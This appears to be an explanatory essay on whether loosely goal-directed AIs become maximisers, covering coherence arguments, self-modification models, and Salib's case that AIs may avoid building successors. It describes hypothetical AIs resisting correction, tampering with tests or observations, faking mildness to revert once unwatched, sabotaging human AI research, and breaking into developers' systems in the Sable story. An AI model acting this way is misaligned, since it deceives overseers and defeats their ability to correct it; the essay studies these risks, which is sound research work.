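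In one of her examples, an AI called Assistant-Bot buys its user a basic gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, having started with a basic membership for $5. This behaviour could still fit a consistent goal, since Assistant-Bot might like agreeing to offers. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these two aims differently in each decision, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to settle on one set of weights.

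The pressure therefore depends on what is happening inside the agent. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is enjoying the view. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We would expect the second car to drive off once the couple resolves the disagreement.

She also argues that reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed. An agent that is sometimes willing to trade a red ball for 10 blue balls and sometimes for 15 will probably settle on a rate in between, such as 12. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. It ends up wanting much the same things as before but wastes less in pursuing them, so it pushes the world further towards them. Similarly, a company that changed its chief executive every few weeks would achieve more if it kept any one of them.

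If a mild agent reforms itself to remove waste, its restraint may be part of what it removes. Suppose the pink-car AI has a real preference for pink cars, but also has habits of stopping work at five o'clock and asking before it spends money. Both habits slightly lower the chance of a pink car. If the preference governs a decision about the AI's own code, the AI will delete the habits, and if they are only habits, it has no other reason to keep them. In this way, the goal-directed part of an agent can grow at the expense of the rest.

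Whether this happens depends on what governs the AI's decisions about its own code. If it also has a firm habit of never editing itself, its preference for pink cars may never lead it to change its code. And if it asks before spending because it cares about its owner's money, deleting that habit would sacrifice something the AI values. If it revised itself, it would then end up making a consistent trade-off between the car and the money.

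### From intelligence to a goal, and from a weak goal to a strong one

Grace was answering the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

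Grace replied that a pressure can make twitching very unlikely without ruling it out. Few agents start out wanting an exact sequence of twitches, and few ways of revising their goals would lead them to want one.

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah replied that she had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He said the argument for coherence works if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things. He objected to arguments that start from intelligence alone, such as the argument that a superintelligent AI must be rational, so it must maximise expected utility, so it must seek power. A very capable expert system, which applies a large store of rules, might not care about anything. Shah also questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

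Grace then split the argument into two steps, from being intelligent to weakly having goals, and from weakly having goals to strongly having them. An agent weakly has goals if it has "some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes", and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah confirmed that he mainly doubted the first step. He accepted that an agent with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones, but he didn't know how powerful that reason was, and neither did Grace. She thought it was probably absent in agents with no goals, and might become substantial as soon as an agent has any goal, or only when the agent is already close to being a maximiser.

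Shah's main doubt offers little reassurance about a mild AI, because the AI's designers have already given it a goal. The important question for such an AI is how strongly the force acts on agents with weak goals.

Richard Ngo, another commenter, disputed whether the move from weak to strong goals has a clear meaning. He compared expected utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, but a real person has no such number. Similarly, he argued, nobody has explained what maximising expected utility would mean for a real agent, except by describing its behaviour, and Shah had shown that any behaviour fits that description. A reader replied that a good theory of health points would greatly help doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that anyone who used it to design an artificial liver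 would go badly wrong.

Ngo's objection is a good reason to distrust precise predictions about how an AI will reform itself. It is less persuasive in simple cases of waste, because we don't need a full theory of Assistant-Bot's preferences to see that it is throwing away a dollar a week.

People have weak and conflicting goals, and they haven't become maximisers. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Many people still answer the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, in a way that no single utility function can explain. Another commenter pointed out that people pursue several goals at once and often accept less than the maximum of each. But people can't directly edit their own minds, so they don't meet the last of AI Impacts' four conditions. An AI that could easily rewrite its code might become coherent much faster, and Grace warns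 that computers have already quickly done things that took humans a very long time.

### Limits that self-improvement may not cross

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger doubts that every agent with some rationality will keep acquiring more. He uses "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, where rational means choosing actions for their consequences.

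Krueger's main example is a program that learns to classify data and is scored on its accuracy on a test. Some cases are ambiguous, so even the best possible predictions would not score 100%. A program with the goal of raising its score would try to tamper with the test, for instance by replacing all the data with examples of one class. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the opportunity. If convergent rationality held in a strong form, they would eventually try to tamper with the test, given enough capacity and training pressure.

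Krueger suspects that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes seek to become more rational, but that there are limits they can't cross by improving themselves. He compares this to counting. Repeatedly adding 1 never reaches ω, the first infinite number, and to get to ω + 1, one has to start from ω. Likewise, an agent might need to already choose its actions for their consequences before it could see any reason to do so more thoroughly.

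He therefore disputes the move from weak to strong goals, at least for agents below some level. He thinks the best argument for his view is that rationality looks like a design choice, since designers can make an agent short-sighted or give it a fixed and faulty picture of the world. Against his view, rational agents may do better in competition, and the simplest way to solve a complex task may be to create a goal-directed process that solves it. Random changes followed by selection could also take a system past a limit that it would never cross deliberately.

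An agent can also get around some limits without changing its code. Krueger mentions an agent without a memory that learned to store information in its surroundings, and a commenter remembered one that stored information in the position of its own arms.

A commenter's example shows how an agent can remove a limit by accident. In the example, an agent is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the same certainty, because it thinks any intelligent system could work out that 51 is prime. The successor therefore doesn't inherit the error. Designers who made the pink-car AI mild by making it certain that one coat of paint always works could lose the mildness in the same way. The AI would see no need to build that certainty into its successor, and without it the successor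 would start checking the paint.

Another commenter denied that any systematic force acts on an AI's basic goals. He imagined a flat plain of possible goals with dangerous patches scattered over it. A good AI starts in a safe place and stays there, but if its goals change because it learns, reprograms itself or suffers a hardware fault, it may end up in a dangerous patch by chance. On this view, an agent with loose goals doesn't tend to become a maximiser, but the looseness is still a risk if it makes the agent's goals more likely to change.

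A third view is that the two sides should not carry the same burden of proof. If there is even a 1% chance that convergent rationality is true, designers who assume it is false need strong arguments. This seems right for a powerful AI that can edit itself. Krueger's observation that programs don't tamper with the test is already fairly reassuring for a program that sorts photographs and has no access to its own code.

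### Why should the goal stay fixed?

The blogger nostalgebraist has questioned the assumption that an advanced AI will end up optimising a fixed goal. People can pursue their aims competently and still revise them as they learn. An AI might do the same, in which case firming up its goals would make it effective without tying it permanently to one of them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a reason for an AI to stop its goal from changing. Suppose an AI learns what people want by updating its utility function. If it judges the future by its current utility function, it will prefer to stop learning, for the same reason that the pink-car AI would turn down a rewrite that made it want blue cars.

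The pink-car AI would welcome being taught to paint the car blue if its goal were to paint the car whatever colour its owner wants. That goal is still fixed, but it allows the owner to change their mind. An agent that changed its goals without evaluating the change first would also have no reason to prevent it. Whether a goal becomes fixed therefore depends on how the agent judges its own future.

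### When an agent can rewrite itself safely

Everitt and colleagues study this with a model of an agent that can modify itself. At every step, the agent acts in the world and also chooses any policy, or any utility function, to use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Later decisions it predicts | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main danger |
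|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Those of its present or its new policy | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Those of its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Those of its new policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent makes the change because it would then get maximum utility whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to win, which is worse by its current utility function, so it doesn't make the change.

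A realistic agent that starts out choosing the best available action will provably keep doing so in every later version, as judged by its original utility function. Suppose a rewritten version would act worse after some observation that could come next. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the rewrite lowers the expected value of its future, and an agent that always takes the best action rejects it. The next version is therefore as good as the first, and the same reasoning applies to each version after that. The agent may still make changes that don't lower the expected value, such as replacing its program with a faster one that does the same things.

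This confirms Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals, but only for agents that foresee the effects of a rewrite and judge them by their current goal. Even these agents protect only what is in their utility function, so a realistic capped-utility maximiser would keep its cap but still build guards for its car. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal, and may stop exploring if exploring lowers its utility. The agent could also tamper with what it observes, for instance by altering the chess program to report a win.

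### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' proof requires the agent to always choose the best action, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent fall slightly short of that.

The imperfect optimiser always chooses an action whose expected future utility is at most ε below the best available. It can get between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and utility counts for a fraction γ as much with each step of delay. Its expected future utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

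Suppose an AI paints one car a day, each worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Painting a car every day from today onwards is worth 10. Suppose the AI then considers a series of rewrites that will keep it working for 66 days and leave it idle for ever after. The work it would lose from day 67 onwards is worth 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ today, or about 0.0096. This is less than ε, so an imperfect optimiser may accept the plan. Valued on day 67, the same loss is 10.

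The general bound follows from the same calculation. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start, and the agent may give up at most ε at the start. So

(loss at step *t*) ≤ ε ÷ γ^(*t*−1)

up to the maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst case comes close to this bound, so the possible loss really can grow exponentially.

Rewriting matters because the limit of ε applies only to the original agent. If the AI couldn't change itself, the limit would still hold on day 67, and the AI would have to keep painting. After rewriting itself 66 times, it is a different agent and doesn't have to come within 0.01 of the best.

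Mistaken knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent makes the same kind of error every day, but it never accepts a rewrite that looks worse to it. It would refuse to become idle on day 67 because it would see that this would leave it with fewer cars. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, its loss stays below 2ε ÷ (1 − γ) however often it rewrites itself.

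The table compares the largest possible losses with γ = 0.9 and both errors set at 0.01.

| Day | Imperfect optimiser that can rewrite itself | Perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| 61 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| 67 and later | 10 (everything) | 0.2 |

The agent with the wrong goal may do worse at first, but from day 30 the imperfect optimiser can lose more. The exact day means little because the two errors are measured slightly differently. It matters more that only the imperfect optimiser's error grows over time.

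The 2016 and 2020 results are consistent. Both concern agents that foresee the effects of rewriting themselves and judge those effects by their present utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2016) also assume that the agent optimises perfectly. Setting ε to 0 in the 2020 result removes the loss and gives the 2016 result.

This is a problem for mild designs, because a mild agent deliberately accepts less than the best result. A satisficer with a threshold 0.01 below the best achievable result would accept the plan to stop work on day 67. Like Armstrong's satisficer, it would also accept a plan to maximise something other than painted cars from that day on. The 2020 result also implies that even a very demanding threshold may not help for long if the agent cares much less about the distant future than about the present.

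The bound describes the worst case, though, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate like this. Their model lets the agent change itself completely at any step, and nobody corrects it. A more patient agent also lasts longer. With γ = 0.99, the AI would have to work for 917 days before it could stop. If its designers cared so little about the future, they would have lost only 0.01 by their own standard. The problem arises when they care about day 67 as much as day 1 and introduced the discount only to make the calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but it could also make errors when reasoning about them.

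### A goal that comes and goes

An agent that acts on a goal only some of the time may still have consistent preferences. In one of Grace's examples, a creature values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. It has no obvious reason of its own to change, because it isn't wasting anything by its own standards. Its makers might still want to change it if, after they had refused to pay $13 for a red ball, it bought them one for $15 on a Tuesday.

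The position is different if the goal comes and goes. Suppose the pink-car AI wants the car to be pink permanently, but has this goal during only one task in a hundred. During that task, it can foresee that it will soon stop caring about the car. If it judges the future by its present goal, as a realistic agent does, it has a reason to make the goal permanent or to build a guard that will protect the car while it doesn't care. It has no particular reason to undo this during the other 99 tasks.

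But the goal also gives the AI no reason to preserve it during those 99 tasks. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee covers an agent that judges every rewrite by the same goal. This AI makes most of its rewrites while it is indifferent to the car, and one of them might delete the goal.

Suppose an AI has a goal that is in force in 1% of its tasks, and in each of those tasks it has a 5% chance of finding a way to make the goal permanent. That is a 0.05% chance per task overall. Suppose each task also carries a 0.1% chance that an unrelated rewrite deletes the goal. After about 460 tasks, the goal is more likely than not to have become permanent or disappeared. It becomes permanent in a third of cases and disappears in the rest. These numbers are invented, but as long as both changes are possible and neither is easy to reverse, the AI is unlikely to stay as it was. A loose agent that can freely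 edit itself may therefore not stay loose, even if the pressure towards coherence is weak.

Designers can influence the outcome. If the goal concerns only the task at hand, such as having the car pink by noon, the AI gains nothing by binding its later self. If the AI cares during the other 99 tasks about letting its owner decide when the goal applies, it has a reason to remove any guard it finds. If it can't edit its own code or build helpers, both probabilities fall towards zero. Running many copies of the AI has the opposite effect, because one copy with the goal active might pass it on to the others.

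## An agent that cannot be sure its successor will share its goals

If the pink-car AI hands its job to a maximiser, it relies on the maximiser having the same goal. Most of the arguments so far assume this and are only about how hard the successor would pursue the goal. But developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and an AI that builds another AI might have the same trouble. A maximiser with a different goal could ignore the car, or take apart the computers that the pink-car AI runs on.

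The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this danger gives most AIs that could improve themselves a strong reason not to. The usual view is that such AIs probably will improve themselves, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states this view.

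### Why a better AI threatens its maker

The standard argument that advanced AI endangers people has three premises. First, aligning an AI with its maker's goals is hard. Second, almost any level of ability can be combined with almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Third, an AI with almost any goal is likely to seek resources, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Anyone who builds an AI more capable than themselves may therefore lose out to a system with different goals.

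Salib accepts this argument and points out that it applies just as well when the builder is an AI. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the maker.

Salib credits Joshua Gans with an earlier economic model of the same problem. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib makes neither assumption, so he has to consider other ways an AI could improve itself and what happens if it solves alignment.

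### New systems, new code, copies and faster chips

Suppose an AI copies its goal into a separate, more capable AI. If the goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes *itself*, the new AI will count only its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects many AIs to have self-centred goals like this, because training usually rewards an AI only for its own actions.

An AI could avoid this rivalry by retraining its own network on the same reward instead of building a competitor. Salib argues that it still couldn't be sure the retrained network would share its goals, because an AI may not have learned the goal that its training rewarded. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect them all. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys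 as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have learned to value bending metal. If retraining taught it to cast paperclips instead, the new version might come to value casting. The new version would make more paperclips but fail by the present AI's goal of bending metal. The present AI can't simply copy that goal into the new version, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to read. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib adds that retraining might produce an AI that breaks into the software that scores it and sets its score as high as possible.

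Exact copies need no training, so they start with the same goals. But if those goals were self-centred, the copies would still be rivals. Salib also notes that large groups, such as companies, often act against the goals of their members. He sees less risk in faster hardware but considers it a limited improvement. The AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing, and a much faster mind might develop different priorities.

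His argument is persuasive about retraining but weaker about copies and hardware. If the pink-car AI doesn't mind who paints the car, it could run a million copies of itself without creating a rival. The copies would share its restraint, though together they might still be very powerful.

The argument also depends on how the AI works. Salib limits his claim about unreadable goals to current machine-learning methods. A satisficer that could become a maximiser by changing one line of its decision rule would keep its utility function, so it would have little doubt about the maximiser's goals. Uncertainty about a successor's goals protects better when the goal and the restraint are hard to separate in a trained network.

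### How sure does the builder have to be?

Suppose an AI that stays as it is achieves its goal with probability *s*. If it builds a successor, the successor shares the goal with probability *p*, and a successor that shares the goal achieves it with probability *v*. If the successor has a different goal, the AI gets nothing. Building then pays when

*p* × *v* > *s*

The table shows how large *p* has to be if *v* is 0.999.

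| Chance of success without a successor, *s* | Smallest *p* at which building pays | Largest acceptable risk that the successor has a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.501 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.951 | 4.9% |
| 0.98 | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Whether an AI should build a successor that might not share its goal depends on how easy the goal is, not on how weakly the AI pursues it. If the AI has a 0.95 chance of succeeding on its own (*s* = 0.95), it risks that chance to gain at most another 0.049, so the successor has to be about 19 times as likely to share its goal as not. At *s* = 0.10, the AI risks 0.10 to gain up to 0.899, so it should build even if the successor is eight times as likely to have a different goal as the same one.

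An AI whose goal has no upper limit is in the same position as one whose goal is out of reach. If it could make a million paperclips by itself and a successor could make a trillion, building the successor yields more expected paperclips whenever *p* is above one in a million. Salib's argument therefore gives a paperclip maximiser, his own main example, much less reason to hold back permanently than it gives the pink-car AI.

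The paperclip maximiser might still wait. Suppose a successor built today would share its goal with probability 0.5, but one built after ten more years of alignment research would do so with probability 0.9. If there is a 10% chance that people will switch the AI off before then, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of a successor that shares its goal, so it waits. If that risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 0.45 chance, which is less than 0.5, so it builds now. For an ambitious AI, uncertainty is mainly a reason to delay, and only if it thinks it is unlikely to be switched off first.

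The comparison also assumes that a successor with a different goal would always stop the AI from achieving its own. But if the pink-car AI only needs the car to be pink at noon on Friday, such a successor might well leave the car alone until then. If the car would still have a 0.9 chance of being pink on time, building the successor is the better choice when *p* × 0.999 + (1 − *p*) × 0.9 is more than 0.95, which requires *p* to be only about 0.51. The AI's caution protects its own goal, so it protects people only from successors that would also threaten that goal.

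### What doubt does to mild designs

Doubt affects mild agents in different ways. Suppose the pink-car AI can again paint the car once (0.96 probability of success), paint, inspect and touch it up (0.98), or build a maximiser that succeeds with probability 0.9999 if it shares the AI's goal. If the AI is only 95.5% sure that the maximiser will share its goal, building is worth 0.955 × 0.9999, or about 0.955.

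| Agent | If the maximiser is certain to share the goal | If it is 95.5% likely to share the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Capped-utility maximiser | Builds it | Paints, inspects and touches up the car |
| Satisficer with threshold 0.95 | May build it | May build it |
| Agent with a range of 0.94 to 0.97 | Rejects it | May build it |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Builds it one time in 10,000 | Never builds it |

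The capped-utility maximiser had the strongest reason to build a maximiser as its successor, but a small doubt about whether the successor will share its goals is enough to make it decide against building one. The satisficer remains indifferent until its confidence in shared goals falls to about 95%, at which point building a maximiser no longer meets its threshold. For the quantilizer, the doubt moves building a maximiser out of the top 1% of options.

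Uncertainty about its successor's goals makes the agent with a target range less safe. It rejected the maximiser because the maximiser was too likely to succeed, but the risk that the maximiser will have the wrong goal brings the expected result back into the range the agent accepts. Its designers would therefore need a separate limit on creating strong optimisers.

### When an AI would improve itself anyway

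Salib argues that whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning an improved version with its present goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
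| Improving, recognising the risk, aligning | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Aligning, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects AIs to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. An AI can't deliberately improve itself or work on alignment until it understands that it has goals and that a stronger system might not share them. Alignment looks hardest because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Human experience fits this order, since most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

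If Salib is right, progress should level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment themselves, but he warns that they could waste it by making AIs superhuman without the AIs' help. His argument also doesn't apply to narrow tools that people use to improve AI, because a tool with no concept of its own goals would not try to protect them.

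In the podcast interview, he says that an AI that solved alignment first would be "off to the races". He concedes that a system only slightly smarter than people might solve the problem faster than they can. The AI's solution would preserve the AI's goals, whether or not they were good for anyone else.

### Simple goals and small steps

Salib argues that the dangerous orders shouldn't worry us much. If solving alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

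This assumes that the problem is about equally hard for people and for AIs, but an AI with a simple goal might find it easier. People want a successor to respect more things than they can list, while the pink-car AI only has to check that its successor cares about one car. It could be confident enough to build a successor while an AI with humane and complicated goals was still hesitating. Caution would then hold back the AIs that people have least reason to fear.

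A simple goal doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. The goal of opening chests was simple, and the AI still learned to collect keys. A successor that understood the test might pretend to care about the car. But when the goal is simple, the AI can state it exactly and test for it in many situations. At *s* = 0.95, raising *p* from 0.94 to 0.96 is enough to make building a successor worthwhile.

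An AI could also improve gradually. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is hopeful about people handing alignment research to trustworthy AIs. It argues that each generation would need to align only a slightly more capable successor. AIs might also be better than people at interpreting another AI's thoughts, because they might "think" in the same language. These advantages would be just as helpful to an untrustworthy AI trying to align a successor with its own goals.

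Readers raised the case of an AI modifying itself. Salib, who posts on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, replied that if a change altered the AI's goals, the new version would want to keep its new goals and refuse to change back. He thought the AI might be able to predict such a shift just before it happened, but he wasn't sure.

An AI could reduce this danger by testing each new version while the old one kept control of the off switch, but small errors would still add up. If each step preserves the goal with probability 0.999, then *p* falls to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.9512, after 50 steps. An AI with *s* = 0.95 could therefore take only about 50 steps, while one with *s* = 0.10 could take about 2,300. This gives an AI with an easy goal a reason to stop improving itself at some point, unless its checks get better as it becomes more capable.

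A cautious AI might also build helpers that are too limited to turn against it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), includes a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable discovers that further training would change its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. It holds back from that kind of improvement, but it breaks into the company that made it and replaces a smaller model awaiting release with its own design. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable also builds versions of itself that are smarter in one field but damaged so that they follow orders. The story is fiction, but it is plausible that fear of a disloyal successor would deter an AI from building independent successors more than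 obedient ones.

### Rivals and replacement

Competition can give an AI reason to build a successor by lowering *s*, its chance of success without one. Suppose the pink-car AI has a 0.95 chance of success if left alone, but a 0.9 chance that a rival will take over first and scrap the car. Then *s* falls to 0.095, and the AI should build if *p* is above about 0.095. Planned replacement also lowers *s*, so an AI that expects its developers to delete it next month may prefer a successor that might not share its goals to no successor.

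Salib accepts that an arms race could override the caution of individual AIs, as it seems to do among human developers. But he thinks AIs might cooperate better than people. They could prove their intentions by showing one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. Only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first, which would also make agreement easier.

Showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, as Salib acknowledges in a footnote. This weakens his case. The AIs he describes hold back from building successors because they can't read the goals in a trained network. If they could check one another's goals well enough to trust an agreement, they might also be able to check a successor's, and would then have less reason to hold back.

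He also suggests that AIs might stop *people* from building stronger systems by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. An AI with a small goal could have good reason to do this, since a new superintelligence is one of the greatest threats to its car. So an AI's reluctance to build a successor doesn't make it harmless, and could lead it to take control of AI research.

### The least cautious AI builds first

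Even if nearly every AI held back, a single exception would be enough to create a strong successor. Suppose each AI able to build one has a 5% chance of doing so, either because it doesn't care what goals the successor will have or because it badly misjudges the risk. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one builds a successor is about 64% among 20 AIs (1 − 0.95²⁰) and more than 99% among 100.

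Errors in estimation can produce the same result even if no AI is careless. Suppose a successor would share its maker's goal with probability 0.90, and each AI needs a probability of at least 0.951 to justify building one, so none of them should build. If their estimates are spread around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 4.5% of them will put the probability above 0.951. Among 50 AIs, there is then about a 90% chance that at least one overestimates the probability by enough to build.

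These calculations assume that the AIs make mistakes independently. Fifty copies of one model would probably reach similar conclusions, so they might all build a successor or all hold back. With only a few kinds of AI, there are fewer chances for an error, but more AIs would share each one.

Salib's argument applies to agents that plan for their own future goals, and many loosely goal-directed agents may not do so. Developers already use AI systems to help build new ones, and a system can do that work as an assigned task without considering whether the new system will share its goals.

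### Mildness as a way to be trusted

Other agents can give an AI a different reason not to become a maximiser. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) accepts Omohundro's view that an imperfectly rational AI usually gains by becoming rational but, as Armstrong does, makes an exception for cases where other agents would treat the AI worse for it.

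Suppose people leave the pink-car AI alone while it is a satisficer with a 0.96 chance of success, but switch off any maximiser they detect. Becoming a maximiser gives it a 0.9999 chance of success if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. The change improves its overall chance of success only if the chance of detection is below about 4%. Above that, even an AI that was already a maximiser would do better by visibly turning itself into a satisficer.

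Miller and colleagues use a game to show why a maximiser may need to change its decision rule rather than simply behave mildly. In the game, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her and has to give something up. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't trust the promise, and both of them lose out. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly prefers to keep its word, she can trust it. Others would likewise distrust a maximiser that promised to stay mild, because it would have no reason to keep its promise once it was strong enough.

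According to Miller and colleagues, an AI will usually change its utility function only if it expects a better result by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of the change. An AI that is far more powerful than all other agents doesn't care how they treat it. Miller and colleagues discuss changes to goals, but the same conditions seem to apply to an AI that adopts a milder decision rule.

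An AI would gain even more by faking the change. It might really become mild but hide a virus near its code that later turned it back. If the mild version cared about staying mild, it would have reason to search for the virus. An ordinary satisficer wouldn't care, and its rule would permit it to become a maximiser again once people stopped watching. To earn lasting trust, an AI would need to adopt both the milder rule and an aversion to changing back.

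Other agents can also exploit a mild agent. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. A satisficer known to accept $20 should expect an offer of $20. If $20 is enough for it, it has no reason to change, but an agent that wants more has a reason to look stubborn.

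The preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a population of "Aggressive" and "Passive" AIs. An Aggressive AI does best when it meets a Passive one, because it gets its way, and worst when it meets another Aggressive one, because they fight. Suppose two Passive AIs get 5 each, an Aggressive AI gets 10 against a Passive one, which gets 0, and two Aggressive AIs lose 15 each. If all the others are Passive, an AI doubles its payoff by becoming Aggressive. Both types average 3.75 when a quarter of the population is Aggressive. Social pressure can therefore keep many AIs mild, but in this example it also rewards some of them for becoming aggressive.

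## Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has written down a decision rule for the AI agents that companies now use. These agents run on language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. A developer turns a model into an agent by letting it run commands, read the results and continue until it marks the task as finished. Because there is no written rule to check, we can't look up whether it permits, prefers or forbids building a strong optimiser. We have to rely on arguments about the agent's training and on what it does in tests and in use.

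### A program as an answer

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a hypothetical language model that seems unable to become dangerous. It wants nothing, remembers nothing from one answer to the next, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. A user who needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow asks for the best way to get them, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

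The user reads the program and decides not to run it. If run, it might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one of the many copies of the model would detect that the copies were badly coordinated and write a better program to link them. Later copies would improve that program, spread to other computers, keep their results in a shared database and shut down duplicates. Each copy would still run for only ten seconds, but the system as a whole would be optimising hard for paperclips.

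The model has no preference for this outcome. It writes the program because training has made it good at answering questions, and a program that tries every idea is a good answer to this one. If the user forbids it to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. According to the essay, the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous methods available to the system regardless of its goals.

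If that is right, making an AI's goals weak won't make its advice mild. But the model's first answer was mild, and it proposed something more extreme only when the user asked for a better way, so the pressure to maximise came partly from the user. The story also depends on somebody running the program, which is a safeguard when a person reads every answer but not when an agent runs its own code. The last step, in which thousands of ten-second thoughts organise themselves into something much more capable, is the least certain. The essay describes how this might happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

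### Do current models stop when the job is done?

In an online discussion in February 2026, one writer observed that most stories about AI takeover involve an AI with an open-ended goal, and asked how a real model might acquire one. The writer thought it could come from training on open-ended tasks, or from a reward that keeps growing with no penalty for taking longer. Training on a limited task might also produce an open-ended inner goal by chance, but the writer considered this very unlikely.

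The writer rejected two more familiar explanations. An AI that gathers resources as a means to some goal has no reason to continue once it has achieved the goal. An AI could in theory work for ever to make its success more certain, but current models don't seem to reason like this, and they stop when they finish the task. If the writer is right, a language model asked to paint a car pink would behave quite unlike a capped-utility maximiser.

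One respondent pointed out that many training objectives, such as being helpful, have no natural end. The writer answered that models trained to be helpful stop without difficulty. The other side attributed this to limited ability, since models lose track of long tasks and learn little as they go. On this view, a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximiser.

Another commenter expected people to simply ask an AI for open-ended action, such as making things go really well for humanity. The commenter also thought it unnatural for a capable mind to care only about narrow things. For example, people who discovered they were living in a simulation would soon care about the computer it ran on, although nothing in their lives had trained them to. It is rare to be indifferent between two options, and rarer still to find nothing better than leaving things alone.

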